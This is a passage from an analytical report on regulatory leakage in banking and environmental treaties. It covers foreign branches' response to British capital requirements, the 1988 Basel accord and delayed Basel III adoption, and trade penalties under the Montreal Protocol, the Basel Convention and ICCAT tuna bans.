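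| Source of extra lending | Branches | Extra lending per branch | Total | Share of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches without a sister subsidiary | 96 | £140 million | £13.4 billion | 22.1% |
| Branches responding to their sister's requirement | 21 | £373 million | £7.8 billion | 12.9% |
| The same branches responding to other banks' requirements | 21 | £233 million | £4.9 billion | 8.1% |
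| All | | | £26.1 billion | 43.1% |

Less than a third of the leakage thus comes from transfers within groups, and the rest comes from competition. If each group had to choose between a branch and a subsidiary, leakage would still be about 30%. It could grow if groups kept the branch instead of the subsidiary, because all their British business would then be outside the FSA's requirements. Turning every branch into a subsidiary would bring those lenders under British rules, but their parents could still lend to British companies from abroad.

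The 43.1% total is less precise than it looks. To compare the two kinds of response, the researchers rescaled their measure of other banks' requirements, then treated the resulting figures as responses to a full one-point rise. The finding that both channels matter is more reliable than the exact split between them.

Aiyar and colleagues also found that the 21 branches with sister subsidiaries lent much more when a sister's requirement rose but did not cut back when it fell. A temporary increase might therefore move business to the branches permanently. However, the evidence is weak, and the result did not hold up when the researchers divided the small sample further.

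### Objections to the estimate

The economist Isabel Schnabel, commenting on the work of Aiyar and colleagues, pointed out that the national figures don't show the same pattern. Average requirements rose sharply around the end of 2003. Lending to British businesses by domestic banks kept growing, though more slowly, while lending by foreign banks shrank. If foreign banks' branches were filling a gap, their lending should have been stronger. Schnabel acknowledged that this comparison doesn't allow for other influences on foreign banks, so it casts doubt on the estimate without refuting it.

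Her other objection is that the FSA set requirements bank by bank. A bank whose requirement rose became less competitive, and its customers could easily go elsewhere. Customers have fewer alternatives when a rule tightens for all regulated banks at once. Aiyar and colleagues accept that lending might then fall by less than their estimates imply, but they reply that the FSA's changes tended to happen together, since average requirements rose and fell with economic growth.

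Whether leakage does harm is also debatable. Ester Faia, the other commentator, argued that such rules are meant to prevent a crisis, not to hold down credit, and that growth in safe loans is no problem. She saw the branches' response as a sign of resilience. Schnabel agreed that leakage can help in a crisis, when companies need other lenders, but thought it undesirable in a boom, when supervisors are trying to slow lending.

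### Lending that moved abroad

Members' own banks can also move their business abroad. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tested for this using the foreign claims that banks from 26 countries held on borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared annual growth in those claims with surveys of each country's bank regulation.

Claims grew faster when the bank's home country had stricter capital rules and more limits on banks' activities, and when the destination had looser ones. A separate analysis of 301 large banks found that those from stricter countries were more likely to open a branch or subsidiary where regulation was lighter. Light regulation alone did not attract much money, but the relationship was much stronger when the destination had an advanced economy and protected property and creditors well.

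The result held when Houston and colleagues allowed for permanent differences between countries and compared changes in rules with changes in lending. They acknowledge that governments could instead have changed their rules in response to the flows. Calculating a leakage rate from the growth in foreign claims would also require knowing how much lending the same rules had prevented at home.

Banks can also expand abroad by buying foreign banks. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border takeovers between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets. The buyers may have been moving business abroad to escape the rules at home. But a takeover can also bring the target under stricter supervision if the buyer's home country regulates the group as a whole.

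A bank's home-country capital rules apply to its lending abroad. Supervisors calculate a multinational bank's capital ratio from the accounts of the whole group, so a loan made by a foreign branch or subsidiary needs capital just as a domestic one does. Danisewicz and colleagues cite a study by Aiyar and four co-authors in which a one-point rise in a bank's capital requirement reduced its lending abroad by 5.5 percentage points. They also cite work on the early 1990s, when Japanese banks that had fallen below the new Basel ratios cut their lending in the United States.

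Danisewicz and colleagues studied banking groups with both a branch and a subsidiary in Britain, using a record of rule changes in about 70 countries. When the home country tightened its capital rules, the branches reduced the growth of their lending to other banks by about 6 percentage points more than the subsidiaries did. This gap appeared only in the quarter when the rules changed, and lending to other borrowers showed no such difference.

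These findings conflict less with those of Houston and colleagues than they seem to. Banks in stricter countries may move more of their business abroad over the years, even though a particular increase in capital requirements makes a bank cut back both at home and abroad. Houston and colleagues also counted restrictions on what banks may do, and a bank may escape some of those by leaving the country. The main risk to a group-wide capital rule is competition from lenders outside it, rather than relocation by the banks it covers.

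### Non-bank lenders

Companies can also raise money without a bank. Aiyar and colleagues checked whether sectors that faced tighter bank credit sold more bonds or shares, and found no sign that they did. Many borrowers can't easily replace a bank loan this way, because the loan has detailed terms and depends on what the lender learns about the borrower. But when bank lending collapsed in 2009, British companies sold far more bonds and shares. Bond and share markets may therefore matter more when all banks cut lending at once.

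Lenders that don't take deposits, often called shadow banks, are closer substitutes for banks. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) compares American mortgage markets where banks faced more regulatory constraints with markets where they faced fewer. Banks retreated where the constraints were tighter, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. In the paper's model of mortgage lending, regulation explains about 60% of the growth of shadow banks and technology about 30%. Online lenders charged 0.14–0.16 percentage points more than others, which suggests that some borrowers were willing to pay for convenience.

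The 60% figure is the share of shadow banks' growth that is due to regulation. It differs from the leakage rate, which is the share of banks' lost business that moved to shadow banks. Suppose shadow banks grow by $10 billion, of which $6 billion is due to regulation. If the rules made banks cut $20 billion, the leakage rate is 30%. If banks cut only $6 billion, the rate is 100%.

Neither study measures private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. The British test covered only bonds and shares. The American study covered mortgages, which are too different from company loans for its percentages to apply to private credit. Private credit funds can negotiate detailed terms and monitor borrowers much as banks do, so their loans are a more plausible substitute for bank loans than bonds were in the British data.

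### Reciprocity

Basel III, the banking standards that followed the 2007–2009 financial crisis, includes a remedy for leakage through foreign branches. Its countercyclical buffer is extra capital, from zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, that a national authority can require when credit is growing too fast and reduce when the economy weakens.

Under reciprocity, foreign supervisors apply a country's buffer to their own banks' lending there. If Britain sets the buffer at 2%, a French bank with £100 million of British loans at its London branch needs £2 million of extra capital, assuming the loans all count in full. The French supervisor imposes this requirement, so Britain doesn't need power over the branch. A British bank with the same loans also needs £2 million, so neither bank gains an advantage from the increase.

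This deals with competition as well as transfers within a group, which is why Aiyar and colleagues considered it crucial. It has several limits:

- Other supervisors have to match the buffer only up to 2.5%. If Britain raised requirements by 5 points, a foreign branch might face half the increase.
- Reciprocity covers the countercyclical buffer, not requirements that a supervisor sets for one bank. The FSA's changes were of the second kind, so the rule would not have stopped the leakage in the British data.
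- It needs a foreign supervisor that has adopted Basel III and applies the charge.
- It doesn't reach bond investors, private credit funds or other non-bank lenders.

The last limit may matter more as reciprocity succeeds. Schnabel warned that blocking leakage between banks would probably push more of it towards capital markets and shadow banks. If branches can no longer supply the £33 million that replaces part of each £100 million cut in lending, some of those borrowers will look for a non-bank lender. Total leakage would then fall by less than £33 million, and supervisors would know less about where the loans had gone.

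Under reciprocity, a country asks the governments of outside lenders to apply its rule to the same business. Those governments have a reason to agree, since they will want the same help when credit grows too fast in their own markets. Unlike the trade measures in the ozone treaty, reciprocity doesn't penalise outsiders or restrict what they sell.

### From one country to many

The foreign branches in the British study already had staff, customers and knowledge of local companies when the rules tightened, and they expanded within a year. A lender starting from abroad would have more difficulty, except with large international borrowers. Houston and colleagues' evidence that money goes mainly to places with reliable laws also suggests that many outside countries would attract little business, however loose their rules. For both reasons, leakage between countries could be lower than one-third.

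Other differences could make the leakage rate higher. The branches' lending was only about 11% of the regulated banks' lending. If the branches had been twice as large and responded just as strongly, the leakage rate would have been about two-thirds, in line with the model in which leakage grows with the outsiders' share. But the response might weaken as branches grow. Aiyar and colleagues found that branches that were large relative to their sister subsidiary expanded by a smaller percentage. They also warn against applying the estimate to other countries, or to Britain in later years, because financial systems differ and branches were becoming more important.

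The branches were also only partly outside the rule. British supervisors could not set their capital requirements, but their home supervisors did, typically at the Basel minimum of 8%. The one-third leakage was therefore from banks under a strict version of the rule to banks under a looser version. A lender with no capital requirement would have had a larger cost advantage than any of these branches.

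## Basel adoption records: what happened when countries implemented late

The 8% minimum that most foreign branches in Britain followed comes from the first Basel accord, which the Committee's members agreed in 1988. They hoped a common minimum would stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting banks in strict ones. But governments have often enacted the standards years apart.

### Japan and the 1988 accord

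Several Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in the early 1980s, and Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital against such losses. The banks objected that they would lose customers to Japanese competitors, whose government required capital of only 4% of deposits.

Capital is usually a bank's most expensive funding, so a bank with little of it can lend more cheaply. If shareholders expect 15% a year and depositors 5%, funding a $100 loan costs $5.80 a year with $8 of capital and $5.40 with $4. That difference of 0.4 percentage points can decide which bank a large company borrows from. According to *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996), a funding advantage had let Japanese banks capture more than a third of international lending.

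In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England proposed a common capital standard for their own banks. The proposal was also an implied threat to other countries' banks, because New York and London were major centres of international banking and regulators there could require foreign banks to meet the same standard before expanding.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that governments reached agreement only after the United States had used its market power to remove the option of keeping the old rules. Suppose the old rules were worth 10 to Japan, a negotiated standard 7, and a standard imposed by the United States and Britain 4. Japan would refuse to negotiate as long as it could keep the old rules. Once it lost that option, it would accept the negotiated standard to avoid the imposed one.

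Japan joined on terms that suited its banks. They had large shareholdings in other companies, bought long before at low prices, and the accord let them count 45% of the unrealised gains as capital. Members also had until the end of 1992 to comply in full. The table shows the share rule for a hypothetical bank with risk-weighted assets of ¥1,000 billion.

| ¥ billion | Before | After share prices fall 25% |
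|---|---|---|
| Market value of shares that cost 60 | 140 | 105 |
| Unrealised gain | 80 | 45 |
| Part that counts as capital (45%) | 36 | 20 |
| Other capital | 44 | 44 |
| Total capital | 80 | 64 |
| Capital ratio | 8% | 6.4% |

This bank would have to cut its assets by a fifth to get back to 8% without new capital. The concession that had made the accord easy to accept in 1988 left Japanese banks exposed to the stock market, and Japanese share prices did fall sharply after 1989. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that from 1990 to 1993 banks with lower capital ratios tended to reduce lending and to issue more subordinated debt, a kind of borrowing that counts towards capital.

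### Who gained from the accord

Economists have studied how bank share prices moved on news of the accord to see which banks benefited. Wagster found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the effects for other countries' banks were not statistically significant. He concluded that the accord had not eliminated the Japanese banks' advantage.

Another explanation is that investors had expected worse. If they feared that Japan's banks would face a harsh standard or lose access to New York and London, milder terms would raise share prices even if the accord still cost the banks something. *The wealth effects of the risk-based capital requirement in banking* (1990) found that shares in large listed banks generally fell when the Committee announced its plan for a minimum capital standard, with the largest losses at banks short of capital. Both results could be right if Japan's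 later concessions more than offset the initial fall.

The accord also left national regulators some discretion, which each could have used to favour its own banks. Wagster, Kolari and Cooper (1996), in *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord*, found that the regulators' announcements moved bank values but gave no country's banks a systematic advantage.

The accord had two stated aims, a sounder banking system and less "competitive inequality among international banks". By this reasoning, every country gains from safer banks, but none wants to tighten its rules alone. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published an article questioning whether common capital rules achieve either aim and whether the second is desirable.

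Oatley and Nabors think the Basel agreement did not have to benefit every country involved. In their model, politicians propose an international institution to solve a political problem at home, and may design it to take wealth from foreigners. American politicians had to satisfy voters who wanted safer banks, but without putting American banks at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. They could do both by imposing a rule on American banks and making Japan's banks accept a similar one.

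Wagster's result fits neither account well. Investors seem to have thought the accord failed to remove Japan's advantage, and Japanese shareholders did not lose, as they should have if it transferred wealth from Japanese banks to American ones. But Oatley and Nabors are explaining why the United States wanted an accord, and a government can misjudge who will gain. Their case that the threat mattered is stronger than any claim about who gained financially.

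### Access to a host market as a trade measure

In 1991, after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed, Congress wrote similar leverage into law. The bank had spread its companies across several countries, so no single supervisor oversaw the whole group. The Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act requires a foreign bank to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening a branch in the United States. The Federal Reserve generally has to find that the bank's home authorities supervise the whole group, and it can close an existing office if they do not. Since 1996 it has also been able to approve banks whose home authorities are still working towards that standard.

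This works as a trade measure because it penalizes banks for their government's conduct, which gives a bank that wants a New York branch a reason to press its government for better supervision. Unlike the ozone bans, the rule needs no treaty, and it applies to members and non-members of the Basel Committee alike. A single country can use it if enough foreign banks want to do business there, though companies in that country then have fewer lenders to choose from.

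Under the 1991 law, a foreign bank's access depends on whether its home supervision is adequate, not on whether its home country adopted the latest Basel standards on time. A country with competent supervisors can therefore be years late without putting its banks' access at risk. The threat of losing access also has little effect when everybody needs the late country's market, as happened with the final part of Basel III.

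### When the final Basel III rules took effect

The Committee published the last part of Basel III between 2017 and 2019. It revised how much capital banks need for credit risk (borrowers failing to repay), operational risk (such as fraud and system failures) and market risk (losses on securities and derivatives they trade). It also added an output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its requirement by using its own risk models.

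Members first agreed to start in January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. None of the six jurisdictions below fully met that date.

| | Most of the package | Market risk | Weakened or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed date | January 2023 | January 2023 | Output floor rises in steps over five years |
| Canada | February–April 2023 | November 2023–January 2024 | Rise in the output floor suspended in 2025 |
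| China | January 2024 | January 2024 | Simpler rules for smaller banks |
| Japan | March 2024 | March 2024 | Some domestic banks had until March 2025 |
| EU | January 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | Market risk postponed twice, with relief planned to the end of 2029 |
| UK | January 2027 (planned) | January 2027; banks' own models January 2028 (planned) | Whole package postponed more than once |
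| US | No date | No date | 2023 draft withdrawn; replacement would lower large banks' requirements |

Simpler rules for small banks are not really a departure from Basel, which is meant for internationally active ones.

The Basel Committee's latest full adoption report, *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), covers progress up to the end of September 2025. By then, the credit risk standards, operational risk standards and output floor were in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions, but the market risk standards were in effect in only about 40%. In more than 40% of the jurisdictions, the final standards had taken effect within the previous 12 months. The Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), issued after a meeting in March 2026, reported that about 75% of jurisdictions had implemented the standards or would soon do so. These percentages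 give the United States the same weight as any other member.

American regulators issued a first draft in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and a revised plan in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for the very largest. After heavy lobbying by the banks, regulators withdrew the 2023 draft and published three new proposals in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). These would cut large banks' requirements by about 5%, according to the Hungarian news report *Lazít a Fed* (Portfolio, 2026).

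The March proposal set no deadline for banks to comply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without a deadline, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start preparing. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of bank supervision, told a congressional committee that she expected to finalise the rules shortly. Portfolio understood this to mean by the end of the year, but EconoTimes noted that the Federal Reserve had given no date.

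In the American case, adoption has therefore been both late and weak. Opponents of the first draft had three years to turn its proposed increase into a cut.

### Did banks in late countries gain market share?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of late adoption on market share. The closest in design is Allen and Chakraborty (2007), *Revisiting the Level Playing Field*. In 1998 Japan departed from the Basel rules by passing a land revaluation law that let its banks report more capital. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* uses this change to test how extra regulatory capital affected the banks' lending. But Japan was loosening a standard it already applied, and a change in its banks' lending does not by itself show whether they took customers from foreign competitors.

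Research on the 1988 accord has often focused on questions other than late adoption. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a 1999 review by Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, focused on whether fixed minimums made banks hold more capital than they otherwise would have. Japan's share of international lending after 1988 would be a poor test because the stock market crash weakened its banks during the same years. Houston and colleagues found that lending grew faster from strict countries to lenient ones, but they compared how strict the rules were, not when countries adopted them.

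Only a few years of data exist on the final Basel III rules, and the United States, the most important late adopter, is hard to study. American banks benefit from a huge home market, and annual stress tests already raise the largest banks' capital requirements, so an American bank may hold no less capital than a European one that has adopted the new rules. Banks also tend to build up capital before a rule takes effect, so the official date is a poor guide to when they changed their behaviour.

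The average advantage may be too small to detect anyway. Mok (2026), in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*, reported an estimate that the final standards would raise the largest banks' requirements for Tier 1 capital, the kind that best absorbs losses, by 1.8%. A bank that needs €100 of Tier 1 capital today would need €101.80.

In the British study, a one-point rise in a capital requirement averaging 10.8% increased required capital by about 9% and reduced lending growth by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. If banks responded in proportion, a 1.8% increase in required capital would reduce lending growth by 1.1 to 1.6 points. If outside lenders replaced a third of the lost lending, they would gain at most about half a percent of the regulated banks' lending. This is a rough calculation, and the market risk rules could matter much more for banks that trade heavily than for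 the average bank.

### How delay spread

How one country's delay affected other countries' rules is much better documented than how it affected market share, because authorities published the reasons for their decisions.

EU law already provided for this situation. It requires the European Commission to monitor how other countries apply the market risk standards. If they diverge significantly, the Commission can postpone the EU's version by up to two years and soften it for up to three. The provision covers market risk because banks can easily sell trading services across borders. The EU thus made part of its commitment depend on what competitors did, as some AI companies have with their pledges to pause.

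The reasons below come from the EU and British authorities' own documents and from legal and trade press reports on them.

| Date | Decision | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EU moves market risk to January 2026 | The United States had not been clear about when or how it would act |
| January 2025 | UK moves the whole package to January 2027 | "more time for greater clarity to emerge" about American plans |
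| June 2025 | EU moves market risk to January 2027 | "delayed implementation of international standards in other major jurisdictions" |
| January 2026 | UK confirms January 2028 for banks' own market risk models | Uncertainty about timing in some other jurisdictions |
| June 2026 | EU adopts three years of relief on market risk | "uncertainties and divergences, particularly in the US" |

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in Britain, made the January 2025 decision to delay Basel 3.1. The date had already slipped by six months. Global Trade Review's *UK regulator delays implementation of Basel 3.1* also quotes the PRA as "taking into account competitiveness and growth considerations", and the final rules in the PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) give the same two reasons.

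Officials argued that adopting the rules for market risk models before other jurisdictions could create "additional operational burdens and complexity for UK institutions", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026). In June 2026 the PRA consulted on further changes to these rules (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*, 2026).

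The European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential requirements* (2025) announced the EU's second postponement of these rules. In the same statement, the financial services commissioner, Maria Luis Albuquerque, called the delays in other countries worrying but said the EU would not join a "race-to-the-bottom".

That used up the two years the law allowed, so in 2026 the Commission turned to softening the rules instead. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lets any bank whose market risk requirement would rise apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. If a bank's requirement is €1 billion under the old rules and €1.25 billion under the new ones, a multiplier of 0.8 brings it back to €1 billion. Banks recalculate the multiplier every three months. A bank whose requirement would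 fall can skip the multiplier and keep the lower requirement.

With the multiplier, the EU can apply the standard on schedule without raising any bank's market risk requirement. It would appear in an adoption table as having implemented the rule. A leakage study would find little business moving elsewhere, because European banks would face no new cost. But banks would not have to hold the extra capital that the standard would otherwise require.

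According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the measures apply from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, objects. They had three months to object, which could be extended by another three.

Delay in some countries also made the rules more expensive for banks in others. A bank that models its own market risk needs more capital for any risk factor without enough recorded prices. Data companies could help by collecting prices from many banks, but the Commission says they have developed few such services because so few banks worldwide use the new models. This resembles the joining game, except that each country that joins would lower the cost for the next.

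### Was the foreign delay the real reason?

Authorities may cite another country's delay because it sounds better than admitting they gave in to their own banks. The British documents openly mention competitiveness and growth, which could have justified a postponement whatever the United States did.

The EU record gives the official explanation more support. The EU applied the rest of the package in January 2025, even though the United States had not adopted it, and delayed only the market risk rules. The Committee's members as a whole have also been slower to adopt the market risk standard than any other main standard. Governments have therefore delayed most where banks compete most easily across borders. But the market risk rules are also unusually hard to apply. The Commission's 2026 act relaxes a test that some trading desks had trouble passing even when their models might have been sound,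 so part of the delay probably had technical causes.

Canada, China and Japan had all started implementing the Basel rules by March 2024, when the United States had only a draft. In 2024, Canada's supervisor postponed the next increase in the output floor to see what other jurisdictions did. In 2025, it suspended further increases, leaving the floor at 67.5%, below the final Basel level of 72.5%. Early adoption therefore did not fully protect Canada's rules from delay elsewhere.

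In 1987 the United States and Britain used access to their markets to make Japan accept common capital standards. When the United States was late implementing Basel rules, the EU and Britain instead postponed or softened their own. Restricting American banks would have hurt European companies, which rely on them for trading and raising money. Reciprocity on the countercyclical buffer would not have helped, because it does not cover the market risk rules.

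The Basel Committee can enforce its standards only by pressing members publicly. Its oversight body has repeatedly called for full implementation, including in May 2025. That month, Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, reported that several national regulators had backed away from the reforms. The Committee also reviews whether each member's rules match the standards (Basel Committee, 2025). Its current reviews cover the limit on banks' total borrowing and the new calculation of risk-weighted assets. It is not due to report on the United States or the EU in either area before the second quarter of 2027.

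## Statistical and comparative studies of trade penalties

The Basel Committee has no trade penalty for members that adopt its standards late, and the ozone treaty combined a trade penalty with a payment, so neither case can isolate the effect of a trade penalty. Researchers have looked for that effect by comparing many countries.

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans applied to every non-party from the same dates, so researchers cannot compare countries that faced a penalty with similar countries that did not. They rely instead on indirect signs, such as whether a country became more likely to join after its main trading partners had joined.

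### Who ratified the Montreal Protocol, and when

Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested whether governments' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol depended on one another. They adapted a probit model, which estimates how likely a yes-or-no decision is. They found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. They also rejected free riding, or benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing, as a motive for not ratifying. They concluded that most governments acted without regard for what others did.

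This result counts against the joining game, in which each new member makes staying out more expensive. But the bans could still have influenced governments that looked ahead. South Korea joined partly because it expected a ban on electronics, which never came. A government in 1990 that expected most of its export markets to join the agreement could be influenced by the bans even if those countries hadn't ratified yet. A yes-or-no model also ignores how long each country took to decide.

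*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used the ratification dates instead. In Wagner's model, each government decides every period whether to join, and the net benefit of joining grows over time. Ratifications speed up as membership grows if each one makes joining more attractive to the remaining governments, and slow down if each one makes free riding more attractive. Wagner fitted the model to the dates to estimate which effect was present and how large it was. He applied the same method to European trade agreements and German investment treaties, and used simulations to explore why governments might influence one another.

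Ratification dates are hard to interpret because governments respond to shared events as well as to each other. Governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund in 1990, and substitutes for CFCs became cheaper around the same time. Either could produce a cluster of ratifications even if governments were not reacting to each other. If they were, the trade bans are only one possible reason, because a growing membership also enlarges the market for substitutes, which lowers the cost of joining for everyone else.

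Dugoua (2021) studied whether the Protocol led to more research on CFC substitutes, and notes that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade as technology changed rapidly. If the treaty caused part of that technological change, its effects on technology and trade grew together and would be hard to separate in a study of ratification dates.

Countries may also have cut CFCs without any trade penalty. Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* found that cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts, and the same factors seemed to explain which countries took part in the original agreement. On this account, the early members were mostly countries that would have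 cut CFCs anyway. This is plausible for that period, but the import ban began only in January 1990, so the study cannot show how later members would have behaved without it.

### A tipping point in the waste trade

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which is unrelated to the Basel bank standards, can be used to study more closely how a trade restriction changes as membership grows. Governments adopted it in 1989 after an outcry over rich countries dumping toxic waste in Africa. Members may not trade hazardous waste with non-members unless a separate, equivalent agreement covers the trade.

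A restriction like this also hurts members, because a country that joins when few others have gives up most of its trading partners. Deltas and Thakur (2023), in *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, estimated this effect from records of waste trade between pairs of countries. They then used the estimates to calculate how joining would change the value of a country's waste trade, depending on how many others had joined.

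| Share of countries that are members | Trade with a non-member | Trade with a member | Overall effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −62% | −23% | −42% |
| 60% | −63% | −2% | −26% |
| 70% | −62% | +30% | +2% |
| 80% | −59% | +83% | +54% |
| 90% | −52% | +182% | +159% |

The trade restriction discouraged countries from joining until about 70% had joined. Above that level it encouraged them, and the incentive grew quickly. The joining game also has a high tipping point when outsiders retaliate, for the same reason, because a country that joins then loses trade too.

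Membership passed 70% and later included almost every country, so something other than waste trade must have brought in most of the early members. Deltas and Thakur estimate that countries belonging to more environmental agreements joined sooner.

Deltas and Thakur also tested whether countries with more trade to gain joined sooner. In simple models they tended to, but the result was statistically borderline. The relationship was much clearer in a model of governments planning ahead, but that model assumes they foresaw exactly when every other country would join. The work was unfinished in 2023, and Deltas and Thakur had not yet taken its most useful step, simulating the same history without the trade restriction.

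The United States never ratified the Basel Convention, but it signed side agreements that let it keep trading waste with members. This exemption removed much of the US penalty for staying out, although the convention would have gained most from US membership.

### Ozone clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements allow another comparison, because governments sign them at different times and only some mention ozone. In the World Bank working paper *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) used a database of these agreements to study both ratification and the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. They found 44 agreements that require countries to control the chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. The earliest, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994.

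Nearly all countries had joined the original Protocol before such clauses were common, so the ratification study covers four later amendments. Countries took years to ratify these. For the London amendment, developing countries took 7.8 years on average and developed countries 4.4. Until a country ratified an amendment, it was a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added, and a new trade agreement gave it more trade to lose.

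The table shows how much each additional trade agreement and each additional ozone clause raised the estimated chance of ratifying in a given year. The ranges come from two statistical models.

| Amendment | Extra trade agreement | Extra ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

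These are relative changes, so a 40% increase would raise a country's chance of ratifying in a given year from 10% to 14%.

This is the most direct statistical evidence that the risk of losing trade encourages countries to join. It has two main weaknesses. First, a government that has decided to open its economy may sign trade agreements and ratify treaties in the same years without one causing the other. One of the two models accounts for permanent differences between countries, but not for a change of government or policy. Second, the first clauses appeared after the London and Copenhagen amendments, so the clause estimates for those two amendments describe only countries that were already late to ratify.

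In the second part of the study, Lundberg and colleagues compared countries' consumption in the three years before and the three years after the signing of each of 265 trade agreements. They measured consumption against the Protocol's limits and estimated limits for the years between deadlines. For example, developing countries could use 15% of their baseline amount of CFCs in 2007 and none in 2010, so the study set targets of 10% for 2008 and 5% for 2009.

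Most countries used less CFC and halon than their Montreal Protocol targets. After they signed a trade agreement without an ozone clause, the average gap below the target shrank by about 70% (980 tonnes) for CFCs and about 37% (97 tonnes) for halons. Countries still complied on average. Freer trade had led members to use more of what the Protocol allowed, which is neither cheating nor leakage to outsiders.

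The increase disappeared where the trade agreement had an ozone clause. CFC consumption fell further below the target than before, and halon consumption did not change. This held whether or not a country could enforce the clause through the trade agreement's dispute procedure, which weakens the case that fear of a trade penalty caused the effect. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that enforcement made no difference because most countries were already complying and the Protocol was binding anyway. The comparison is also uneven, since only eight of the 44 agreements lacked enforceable clauses.

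The clauses were also not added at random. *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, reports that half of the 44 agreements were between one developed country and one or more developing ones. Most took effect after developed countries had finished phasing out most of the chemicals, but while many limits on developing countries were still tightening. A developing country that accepted a clause then may already have planned to cut its consumption, or may have received help to do so. The two papers share their data, so they count as one piece of evidence.

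The World Bank version also finds that when a country's limit on HCFCs, an early replacement for CFCs, fell by 1%, its emissions of HFCs rose by about 0.19–0.25%. The Protocol did not yet cover HFCs. Trade agreements made this shift larger, and the ozone clauses did nothing to prevent it. Restricted activity can therefore move to an unrestricted product as well as to an outside country, and a penalty aimed at outsiders does not affect the shift between products.

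### Import bans on Atlantic tuna

Trade penalties are harder to make work in fishing because a ship can register in another country. A ship follows the fishing rules of its flag state, the country that registers it. If that country hasn't joined the body that manages a fishery, the ship has no duty to respect the body's catch limits. DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, writes that efforts to persuade such countries to join had met with little success.

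The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) turned to import bans in the 1990s. In August 1997 the United States banned Atlantic bluefin tuna caught by vessels from Panama, Honduras and Belize, the first time it had used sanctions agreed by the commission. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service (1997), the American regulator, all 24 members had agreed to the commission's recommendations and were expected to act on them. Customs officers could enforce the ban because every bluefin shipment already needed a document about the catch. The National Marine Fisheries Service gave Panama until January 1998, and promised to lift the ban on each country once the commission found that its fishing practices met the rules.

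The clearest sign of a change in behaviour comes from Honduras, whose shipping register began to require owners of international fishing vessels to swear that they would not fish for tuna. If an owner does not, the register adds a ban on tuna fishing to the vessel's certificate. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, says this follows a resolution by the commission.

Other countries later faced similar measures. In 2004 the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Atlantic Trade Restrictive Measures* lifted some American bans on bluefin tuna, bigeye tuna and swordfish and imposed others. The countries affected were Honduras, Belize, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Sierra Leone, Bolivia and Georgia. In 2011 ICCAT lifted its measures against Bolivia and Georgia.

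| Flag state | Import measure | Member at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | US ban from January 1998 | Yes |
| Honduras, Belize | US bans from 1997; changed in 2004 | Yes |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines, Sierra Leone | Part of the 2004 changes | Yes |
| Bolivia, Georgia | Part of the 2004 changes; ICCAT lifted its measures in 2011 | No |

ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2024-25* (2025) lists five of the seven countries as members, which fits the idea that bans encourage joining. But members also get a say in how much each country may catch, so some of the five might have joined anyway. ICCAT also lifted its measures against Bolivia and Georgia, which suggests that a country could regain its trade without becoming a full member.

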